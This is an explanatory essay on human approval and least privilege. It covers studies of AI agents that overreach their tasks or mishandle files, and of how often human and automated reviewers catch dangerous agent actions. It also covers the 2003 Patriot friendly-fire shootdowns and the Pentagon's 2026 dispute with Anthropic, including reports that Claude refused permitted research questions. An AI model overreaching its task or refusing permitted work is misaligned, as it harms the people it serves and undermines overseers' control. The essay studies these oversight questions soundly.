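# Human approval and least privilege in military and financial AI: what the delay costs and what has replaced it

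## What an approval step is and how its cost is counted

An approval step is a point at which an action waits for a person to approve or reject it. It can stop an error before it does harm, but it takes time. People disagree about when the protection is worth the delay, both in military systems that draw up target lists and in bank systems that check instant payments.

A hypothetical building firm illustrates how the terms differ. It owes money to timber merchants, electricians and plant-hire companies. Its bookkeeper has installed a program that reads each invoice, finds the matching order and can send money from the firm's bank account.

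With a *human in the loop*, the program proposes a payment but cannot send it until the bookkeeper approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the program sends payments by itself while the bookkeeper watches and can stop one. When she is away from her desk, payments wait for her approval in the first case but still go out in the second.

*Advance authorisation* is approval given once for a class of actions within stated limits, so that each action doesn't need its own. She might let the payment program pay any invoice under $500 from a supplier on her list without asking her. *Automated review* is a rule, a model or a risk score that checks a proposed action in place of a person, or before a person does. A second program could, for example, hold back any invoice that differs from the order. *Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the access and powers its present task needs,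 for only as long as it needs them. The payment program could then pay listed suppliers from one account during the Friday payment run, but could not touch the payroll.

In practice, people mix these. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, which are programs built on a language model that write code, run commands and open files. 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% said they restricted what the agent could reach, and 50% said they required an extra human review for high-risk changes. The survey was meant to measure independence on a five-step scale by Feng and colleagues, in which the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver is roughly in the loop, and an observer is roughly on it. People in the pilot found these options slow and difficult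 to interpret, so the final survey used a plain scale from close supervision to independent work.

### How narrow the powers are

Saltzer and Schroeder stated the rule of least privilege in 1975, and ever since, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), the ideal has been a separate set of permissions for every task. Firms assigned permissions by job role instead, because they could not issue an employee a new set each time the work changed. An AI agent receives its task as machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions when the task is assigned. This is attractive because an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential it never received. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the limits should change with the task, and that wider access should need explicit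 authorisation instead of carrying over from the agent's initial permissions.

"Only what the task needs" can mean several things for an agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate five levels, which look like this in the building firm:

| Level | What it limits | In the building firm |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | Inbox, order book and payments, but no payroll |
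| Invocation | Whether the present step needs the tool | No payments while the program is still reading invoices |
| Argument | The recipient, amount, file or other detail of an action | Listed suppliers only, up to $2,000 each |
| Data | How much information comes back to the agent | The supplier's balance, without the full bank statement |
| Delegation | What a helper program receives | The helper that reads scanned invoices cannot pay them |

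Many agents already fail to meet the first row of that table. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool, which has no reason to read private email. But tight limits on each tool are not enough, because steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. An agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and send email can email that file to someone. Surapani and colleagues therefore want checks that consider earlier steps as well as the current one.

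Limits on a program's powers and human approval can partly substitute for each other. If the program can pay only a dozen listed suppliers, and never more than $2,000, most of the payments that would worry the bookkeeper are impossible and she has little left to approve. If it can empty every account, her approval may be the only protection against a forged invoice for the whole balance. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic, describes the same trade-off in its coding agent. Asking before each command keeps users safe until they tire of clicking. A sandbox, which closes the agent off from the rest of the machine, is safe but must be configured for each new capability. Anthropic considers it unsafe in most situations to switch the prompts off altogether. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian,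 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

Narrow permissions also cause delays. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) discusses an attack that would have been prevented by a token limited to read access to a single code repository. But the same user may next ask the agent to fix a broken build, which requires changing code, and later to work in a different repository. Someone has to approve each expansion of access, which brings back the approval step at a different point. The remedies the paper lists include credentials that last for one task, automatic expansion of access under a written policy, and "pre-authorised envelopes", which is another name for advance authorisation.

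Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about 77 combinations of work and agent action, pairing eleven kinds of development work with seven kinds of action. In 48 of them, developers who gave their agents more independence also more often approved actions without close review. They did not make up for this with other safeguards. The developers were describing their own habits, and the sample was not representative, but the pattern is the opposite of what is needed if approval is to make up for broad access.

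### What the prompt asks

Wang and colleagues catalogued 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them stop at some point to ask the user for approval. The prompts differ first in the answers they accept:

- Yes or no.
- Yes or no with a memory, usually a button marked "always allow", which covers the same action for the rest of the session or for good.
- Approve, edit or reject, so that the bookkeeper can correct an amount and then let the payment go.
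- Tiers, in which some actions pass, some bring a warning, some need a further proof of identity and some meet a refusal.
- Approval with comments, typically on a plan before work begins.

The "always allow" button is the most common of these in commercial products and weakens least privilege the most. Each click expands the agent's permissions, and only two of the 21 products let users narrow them again.

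One approval can also cover a single command, a whole plan, or everything until the user logs out. The bookkeeper could approve one payment, Friday's list, or the program for the day. Products also differ in what triggers the prompt. Some ask before every action. Others ask only when the agent tries to leave its sandbox, when a risk estimate passes a threshold, when the action matches a list of dangerous patterns, or when the agent's confidence is low. Surapani and colleagues favour sorting actions by risk. In their scheme, low-risk reading goes ahead under narrow permissions and is logged, medium-risk actions must pass an automatic check at the service that carries them out, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need the owner's fresh approval.

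What the person sees matters at least as much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge by (some reports fall under both). A prompt typically shows a command but not its effect, so a developer who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. The bookkeeper has the same problem if her screen shows only "Allow payment?" She needs to see that $4,310 is going to a timber merchant whose account number was changed yesterday because of an email.

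Software can misinterpret even a considered answer. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that a run of approvals may reflect tiredness rather than a settled preference. This is a problem for any product that uses past approvals to decide what to stop asking about. A refusal may mean "not this payment" or "stop paying this supplier", and the agent cannot tell which from a yes-or-no prompt.

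### How much time there is, and how many people it takes

The *time budget* is the time between learning of the need for a decision and the last moment at which acting still works:

time budget = warning time − sensing time − time the action itself takes

Suppose a timber merchant emails the building firm at 3 p.m. and offers 2% off if the money arrives by 5 p.m. The warning time is 120 minutes. The program checks the inbox every half hour, so sensing can take up to 30 minutes, and the bank takes another 60 to move the money. In the worst case, 30 minutes remain, which is enough for a three-minute review if the bookkeeper sees the request within the first 27.

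Approval often fails because the wait for a free reviewer can be much longer than the review. The time available for approval can also change. If the program checked the inbox every minute, the bookkeeper would have 59 minutes instead of 30. When someone says there is no time for approval, the cause may be slow sensing or a slow bank. If the time available really is shorter than a person needs to read the request, nobody can approve the individual action. The remaining options are advance authorisation, automated review, and human decisions at an earlier point, such as whether to run the program that day.

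Staffing is a matter of multiplication:

reviewers needed = actions per hour × hours per review

A payment company that reviews 600 actions an hour, at three minutes (0.05 hours) each, needs 30 reviewers. That is a minimum, because it assumes the actions arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. If 900 actions arrive in the busiest hour, the company needs 45 reviewers. Otherwise a queue forms, and the time actions spend in it counts against the time budget.

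Both the number of requests and the time per review can fall. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut requests by 84%. If narrower powers did the same, 600 requests an hour would fall to 96, which is work for five people. As for review time, a single reviewer who faces 600 actions an hour has six seconds for each, and people have worked at close to that speed. In Yan's (2026) experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or just under eight seconds each. At that pace, two reviewers could keep up with all 600 actions. A staffing estimate is therefore of little use without knowing how long a review takes and what a reviewer can notice in that time.

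### Whether a review pays

Per proposal, a review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *w* + *D* + *f* × *G*

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, where *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* is the *catch rate* (the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops), and *L* is the loss from each wrong action that goes ahead. The right side is the cost of the review, where *w* is the cost of labour, *D* is the loss from delay, and *f* × *G* is the loss from *false positives*, which are sound actions or harmless objects that a check flags as bad. *f* is the share of all proposals that are sound but stopped, and *G* is the value lost with each one.

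In an invented example, one payment in 500 is wrong (*p* = 0.002), the reviewer catches 60% of those (*d* = 0.6), and a wrong payment costs $20,000. The review then prevents $24 of loss per payment on average. Labour costs $4 per payment (three minutes at $80 an hour), and delay costs $6. One payment in a hundred is sound but fails the review, at $300 each, which adds $3. The review therefore costs $13 per payment, $11 less than the loss it prevents.

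If the catch rate falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the benefit drops to $8, which is less than the review costs. The break-even catch rate is 0.325. The delay costs $6 at either catch rate, but the most it could cost before the review stopped being worthwhile is $17 at a catch rate of 0.6 and $1 at 0.2.

People who argue against an approval step because of the delay usually state *D* and leave out *d*. They describe the lost discount, or its equivalent, and conclude that the step has to go, but nobody can tell that from *D* alone. A defence of approval that assumes the person would have caught the error doesn't settle the question either.

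By the same inequality, least privilege weakens the case for approval. If each payment is capped at $2,000, the most a wrong payment can cost falls by 90%. The review then prevents $2.40 of loss, which is less than the cost of the labour alone, so the bookkeeper should probably stop doing it.

The sum has three weaknesses. *L* is an average, and if most of the danger lies in one disaster that has never happened, that average is a guess. The variables are also not independent, since a longer review raises *w* and *D*, and presumably *d* as well. And some losses, above all deaths, have no agreed price, so whoever does the sum has to choose one or count lives and money separately.

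### What is known about the catch rate

Much of the recent data on approval steps comes from studies of coding agents and everyday errands, where researchers can plant an error and count how many people stop it. These figures apply only loosely to a missile battery or a payments desk, but they give an idea of the range.

Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action before it ran blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. In the inequality, *d* was therefore about 0.6 and *f* just under 0.04.

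That catch rate is probably higher than it would be in practice, because more than a third of the proposals were bad, and a person who meets a bad proposal every few minutes has reason to stay alert. The rate also depends on what counts as wrong. Of the 34 participants who had to approve each action, 30 let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few people would mind. Excluding that item, they stopped 68% of the bad proposals.

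Reviewers do worse in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of poor review, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer at the invented payment company would approve 99.8%. Anthropic also reports stronger evidence from a controlled study, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where a dangerous command replaced a routine one. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode, the company's automated review, caught 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result, so outside replication would be useful. If the catch rate for payments is anywhere near 13.6%, the invented review prevents about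 $5.44 of loss, which is less than the combined cost of labour and false positives, so it would lose money even if the delay cost nothing.

Tiredness explains the fall over a long session, but even a fresh reviewer may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

Handing some of the decisions to an automated reviewer or to rules written in advance does not straightforwardly solve the problem either. Yan gave another group an automated reviewer that approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to a person, including all 7 that overreached. People in this group stopped 53.9% of the overreaching actions and approved the rest. A further group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and stopped about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who were asked to approve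 each action. Advance authorisation accounted for few of this group's failures, since 114 of its 140 rules were "ask me" and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead when asked on the spot.

When a program screens payments first, the value of a human review depends on which payments the person sees. Suppose the program flags 2% of all payments and, borrowing Anthropic's 89%, that these include 89% of the wrong ones. About 9% of the flagged payments are then wrong. If the bookkeeper catches 60% of the wrong payments she reviews, each review of a flagged payment prevents roughly $1,070 of loss, compared with $24 when she reviewed every payment. Each review of an unflagged payment would prevent less than $3.

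*D* can also be negative. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks and ask for confirmation only at the end. A user who finds a mistake then has to trace it, correct it and have the agent redo every later step. The researchers built a model to place checks midway by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to redo work. Among 48 participants, the midway checks cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% preferred them. The saving came from work that the agent could redo. If an action can't be reversed, such as a payment to a thief, a late check saves nothing, so approval has to come before the action and fit within the time budget.

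## Patriot air defence in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery's crew can set it to fire only with human approval (human in the loop) or to fire automatically unless a human intervenes (human on the loop). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and, by mistake, at two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

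### From radar track to launch

According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a typical battery has a radar, several launchers, support vehicles and an engagement control station, where the crew sits. The radar picks up an object and a computer classifies it, largely by how it flies. The battery also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Missiles don't answer, so getting no reply counts as evidence that the object is a missile, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't answer either. The crew then considers whatever else it knows and applies its rules of engagement, the orders that set out what it may fire at and when.

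John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, describes two Patriot firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise a launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight in either mode.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. For Safeguard, a false alarm mattered little compared with a miss. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among far more aircraft, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the mode in case a Cold War attack required it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because engaging a ballistic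 missile is too complex and too fast for a person to control each step.

Hawley gives no figure in seconds, but a rough calculation is possible. Ignoring air resistance, a missile on the most efficient path to a target at distance *R* flies for √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 150 km, that is about 175 seconds. Suppose the radar needs 60 seconds to pick the missile up and settle on a track, and the interceptor has to leave 55 seconds before impact:

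time budget = 175 − 60 − 55 = 60 seconds

The 60 and the 55 are invented, and the real figures vary with the missile and the battery's position. Intercepting higher up leaves less time, and the coalition wanted high intercepts in 2003 because it feared chemical warheads, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee. If ten missiles arrive together, a single approver has six seconds for each.

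### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's IFF before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches on the way home. The board nevertheless concluded that the IFF was faulty, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

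As the pilot began his descent, the Tornado's flight path matched the battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. At 2:48 a.m. local time the interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men.

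The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped, but the crew could not know that, and it might have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

Several safeguards were missing:

- The battery could query Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used.
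- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of who was flying where.
- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the board thought they should have been limited to the known threat from Iraq.
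- The planners who set the return route had not allowed for the arcs of fire of the Patriot batteries.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The self-defence rule in effect authorised crews in advance to fire at anything classed as an anti-radiation missile, and the class was too broad. Narrowing the class, loading the codes or moving the route would not have reduced the minute the crew had to decide, because all of that happens before an aircraft appears on the screen. Of the eight contributory factors the board listed, only the rules of engagement and the doctrine of firing early had much to do with how long a crew may wait.

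US investigators put more weight on the transponder. They found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports.

The Ministry of Defence summary does not state which mode the battery was in. It describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from headquarters. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic". In either mode, the crew had about a minute to refuse the shot.

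### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added an approval step. Batteries kept their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look before anything launched.

Eleven days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 past Karbala on his way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. In his last email home he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003). The clock time is uncertain, though a user-written entry, Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, gives 00:45 local time. The rest of the sequence comes from Hawley and from two press reports on US Central Command's summary of its investigation, The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles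 Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News article:

1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, which marked the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops beside it.
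3. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order to bring launchers to ready.
4. Two interceptors launched.
5. White radioed that he could see two launches and tried to evade them. Less than ten seconds later they destroyed his aircraft, by his father's account of what Navy officials told him.

The press reports differ over the third step. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The passage that NBC News Clone quotes says the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", and that soldiers broke procedure in doing so. Hawley's explanation fits both reports. He says the tactical director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or forgot in the rush. Because the system was showing a missile track, the order to get ready caused them to fire. The new approval step was in place,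 but on this account the person responsible for it approved a launch without realising it.

Central Command found that the second battery's report, which seemed to confirm the first, made everyone more confident, but it may not have been independent evidence. According to Hawley, investigators later attributed the missile track to electromagnetic interference between radars. There was no missile, and when the interceptor's own seeker searched for one, it found the F/A-18. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, writes that crews' screens sometimes showed incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist. If interference produced both reports, the second added almost no evidence. Central Command gave a simpler account, that both batteries mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, but its summary did not explain how.

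An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptors after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and the reported gap of ten seconds between White's radio call and the impact supports his view. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### Two engagements out of eleven

Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, were friendly fire. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, assuming the engagements were independent. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* gives a higher count of three friendly targets in 12 uses. The third is probably an incident in which a US F-16 pilot thought a Patriot radar had targeted him and fired at the battery, which did not shoot at him.

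The two aircraft accounted for about one in 20,000 of some 41,000 coalition sorties. The Defense Science Board points out that there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and that the batteries had perhaps millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. At that ratio, even such a low error rate produces two false targets alongside nine real ones. To reduce the expected number of these errors to 0.1 in a war of this size, the rate would have to fall to one in 410,000 flights.

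The crews' catch rate can't be calculated from this evidence, because neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board's public summary gives the number of false tracks they rejected. The rate would be 90% if they rejected 18 and fired on two, but zero if they rejected none.

### Hawley's case for training, and the case for speed

The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. Studies he worked on before 1984 had found automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because software handles ambiguous cases badly, and in 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on that mode.

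His main argument is that supervising an automated system takes more skill than operating one by hand. Someone who controls each engagement gets regular practice and keeps track of what is in the air. A supervisor may have nothing to do for most of a day, then has to notice that a track looks wrong, work out why and step in before the launch. Doing this well requires knowing how the software classifies objects and where it tends to go wrong, as well as practice on difficult cases, which simulators reproduce poorly.

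According to Hawley, the Army did the reverse after 1991, shortening training, putting less experienced soldiers in the crews and drilling them in fixed procedures. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require "positive human control", which could amount to somebody sitting at the console. He is no longer sure what adequate training for this kind of supervision would be, because people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens.

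Hawley draws on long experience and automation research, but he does not compare well-trained Patriot crews with poorly trained ones. The British board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but criticised the training for covering generic threats and not false alarms or the specific threats Iraq posed. This suggests that what crews practise may matter as much as how long they train.

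The argument against slower firing is that it would let real missiles through. The Defense Science Board accepts that defending against heavy missile attacks requires a largely automatic design. It judged eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. A single missile reaching a crowded camp could have killed far more than three people. Hawley also accepts that automation is needed when many missiles arrive at once, and warns that a crew that trusts the system too little can be overwhelmed.

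Events after the second shootdown support this reply. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each engagement. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this and that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done.

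The argument that human approval takes too long is therefore convincing for ballistic missiles but much weaker for the Tornado, whose changing flight path would probably have shown that it was not a missile. Iraq also did not launch the mass attack that automatic mode was meant for. There were nine engagements in 30 days, an average of about one every three days, so the difficulty was having only a minute for each missile rather than having many to deal with at once.

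### What changed

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and repairs to Mode 4, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

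By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added oversight to its firing decisions and was teaching trainees to question the system's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. But courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and similar errors still appeared in tests. The Air Force still held firing authority. Hawley does not report that the Army removed automatic mode. A later commentary, Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future*, describes rules that let crews respond rapidly to ballistic missiles but treat aircraft and cruise missiles differently because those move more slowly. This division is sensible because it gives people more control where they have more time.

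### Friendly fire since then

The crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute, but more time does not always lead to a decision. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports the Navy's finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. During that time, word spread that the ship might be firing at its own side.

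In the Iran war, friendly fire destroyed three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members ejected safely. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences in a statement quoted by Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites Congressional Research Service data that also list the cause as friendly fire. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired all three missiles, and HuffPost Greece's *Αμερικανικό F-16 έπεσε στα Στενά του Ορμούζ* (2026) reports that Washington has acknowledged that an allied aircraft was responsible. None of these accounts mentions an automatic firing mode, and if the Journal's sources are right, a person decided to fire each time. The losses are therefore not evidence for or against using an automatic mode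 around friendly aircraft.

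## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the ninety-second missile scenario

In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's AI work, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a hypothetical question. If hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's model Claude could help stop them, would the company refuse because it doesn't allow Claude in autonomous weapons? In Michael's later accounts, there are ninety seconds to act, about half a minute more than the Patriot crew had when it fired on the Tornado.

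### Two accounts of one answer

People familiar with the administration told Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that Amodei's answer was to check with Anthropic in the middle of the attack. In the same article, an Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract the company had proposed would have let its models support missile defence.

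Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) in March that, as he remembered it, Anthropic's side said the missile barrage might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens and you need an exception." He said 20 people in the room could confirm it. In the part of a podcast quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he says Anthropic simply agreed to one exception for the missile and another for a swarm of drones.

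So even by Michael's account, Anthropic was willing to permit missile defence in some form. The two sides still disagree about the phone call, and the words he recalls could mean two things. Amodei may have wanted a call while missiles were in the air, which would be absurd, or a call whenever the Pentagon thought of a new kind of use, which would be a nuisance but would not use up any of the ninety seconds. The draft contracts from that December would probably be better evidence than anyone's memory of the meeting.

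### From the deadline to the courts

Michael had taken over the AI work in August 2025. He says he found 25 pages of things he could not do with Claude, including planning strikes. Anthropic says it sought only two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, about the model's part in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael recalls taking it as a warning that the software might refuse requests or become unavailable during the next operation. Claude had until recently been the only model cleared for classified work, so the military had no substitute.

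*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the appeal court's account of what happened next. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. At the meeting, Amodei repeated that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that if Anthropic refused, Hegseth would compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, and would also label it a supply chain risk. Anthropic rejected the wider "any lawful use" demand on 26 February.

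President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. According to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. It won in California in August 2026, where the judge found that the government had misused one of the laws and punished the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September it lost two to one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeal court. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the outcomes differed because the law in the California case concerns sabotage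 by an "adversary", while the law in the D.C. case covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority did not require hostile intent.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts under one law, while the California injunction bars it from using the other.

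### Whose approval?

This dispute mixes two kinds of approval. A soldier may have to approve a shot, and a vendor may have to approve an exception to its terms of use. Only the soldier's approval has to happen during the attack. The vendor can permit missile defence in the contract months earlier, so the operator doesn't have to wait for its approval.

The vendor's say over how its model is used and the soldier's approval are also independent. "All lawful uses" removes the first but leaves the Pentagon's own rules on the second unchanged. A contract could also let Claude fire interceptors without human approval while banning its use for surveillance. Agreeing with Michael that nobody should have to phone a company during an attack therefore doesn't commit anyone to a position on whether an operator should approve the launch.

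Michael has a better argument that doesn't depend on the ninety-second scenario. He told the podcast that "exceptions doesn't work" because he could not predict twenty years of uses, and he told Pirate Wires that he could not list every exception for a department of three million people. This is the usual problem with least privilege, because somebody has to approve each expansion. One clause on defence against incoming missiles and drones would have covered both of his examples, but not the uses he hadn't yet thought of.

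A model can also refuse a request that the contract permits. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed the D.C. Circuit that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the court found it reasonable to fear deaths if a model refused during an operation. Anthropic later resolved those refusals, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes, and the government dropped its claim that the company could alter the model after delivery. But a refusal in the middle of an attack would be worse than a phone call, and even a vendor that accepts "all lawful uses" can supply a model that refuses. Testing the model on the actual task beforehand protects against that.

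### What fits into ninety seconds

The ninety seconds must be a window within the missile's flight, because even at twenty times the speed of sound, or about 6 km a second, a missile from China would need nearly half an hour to cover 10,000 km. Michael connects the figure with Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which would put some of its weapons in orbit, so he probably means the first minutes of flight, while the missile's engines are still burning.

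He hasn't made clear what starts or ends the ninety seconds, and the result depends heavily on both. In an example with invented figures, sensors need 30 seconds to detect the missile and establish a track, and the interceptor flies for 50 seconds.

| What the ninety seconds cover | To subtract | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| From the missile's launch to the last useful hit | 30 for sensing, 50 for the interceptor's flight | 10 seconds |
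| From a firm track to the last useful hit | 50 for the interceptor's flight | 40 seconds |
| From a firm track to the last moment for firing | Nothing | 90 seconds |

Michael told Pirate Wires that a person could not see, target and shoot the missile in the time, which seems to describe the first row. Ten seconds is enough time to press a button but not to find anything out. In the third row, the operator would have more time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and the argument from delay would be much weaker. A barrage leaves less time per missile in every row. One person judging ten missiles separately would have one to nine seconds for each, but could instead approve fire against the whole barrage.

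Michael also said it was impractical to station people in space to do this. That would be unnecessary, because an operator on the ground could approve a shot fired from orbit, and the signal would add well under a second of delay each way.

### What thirty seconds would cost

The time budget is partly a matter of money. An interceptor in orbit can hit a rising missile only if it happens to be close enough when the missile launches. Its reach is roughly its speed multiplied by its flight time, and the area it covers grows with the square of that reach. If a person takes *d* seconds to decide, out of *T* seconds that the interceptor could otherwise spend flying, the number of interceptors in orbit has to grow by a factor of

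(*T* / (*T* − *d*))²

Taking Michael's ninety seconds as *T*, and a constellation that would need 1,000 interceptors if it fired instantly:

| Seconds for the decision | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | about 1,270 |
| 30 | 2,250 |
| 45 | 4,000 |
| 60 | 9,000 |

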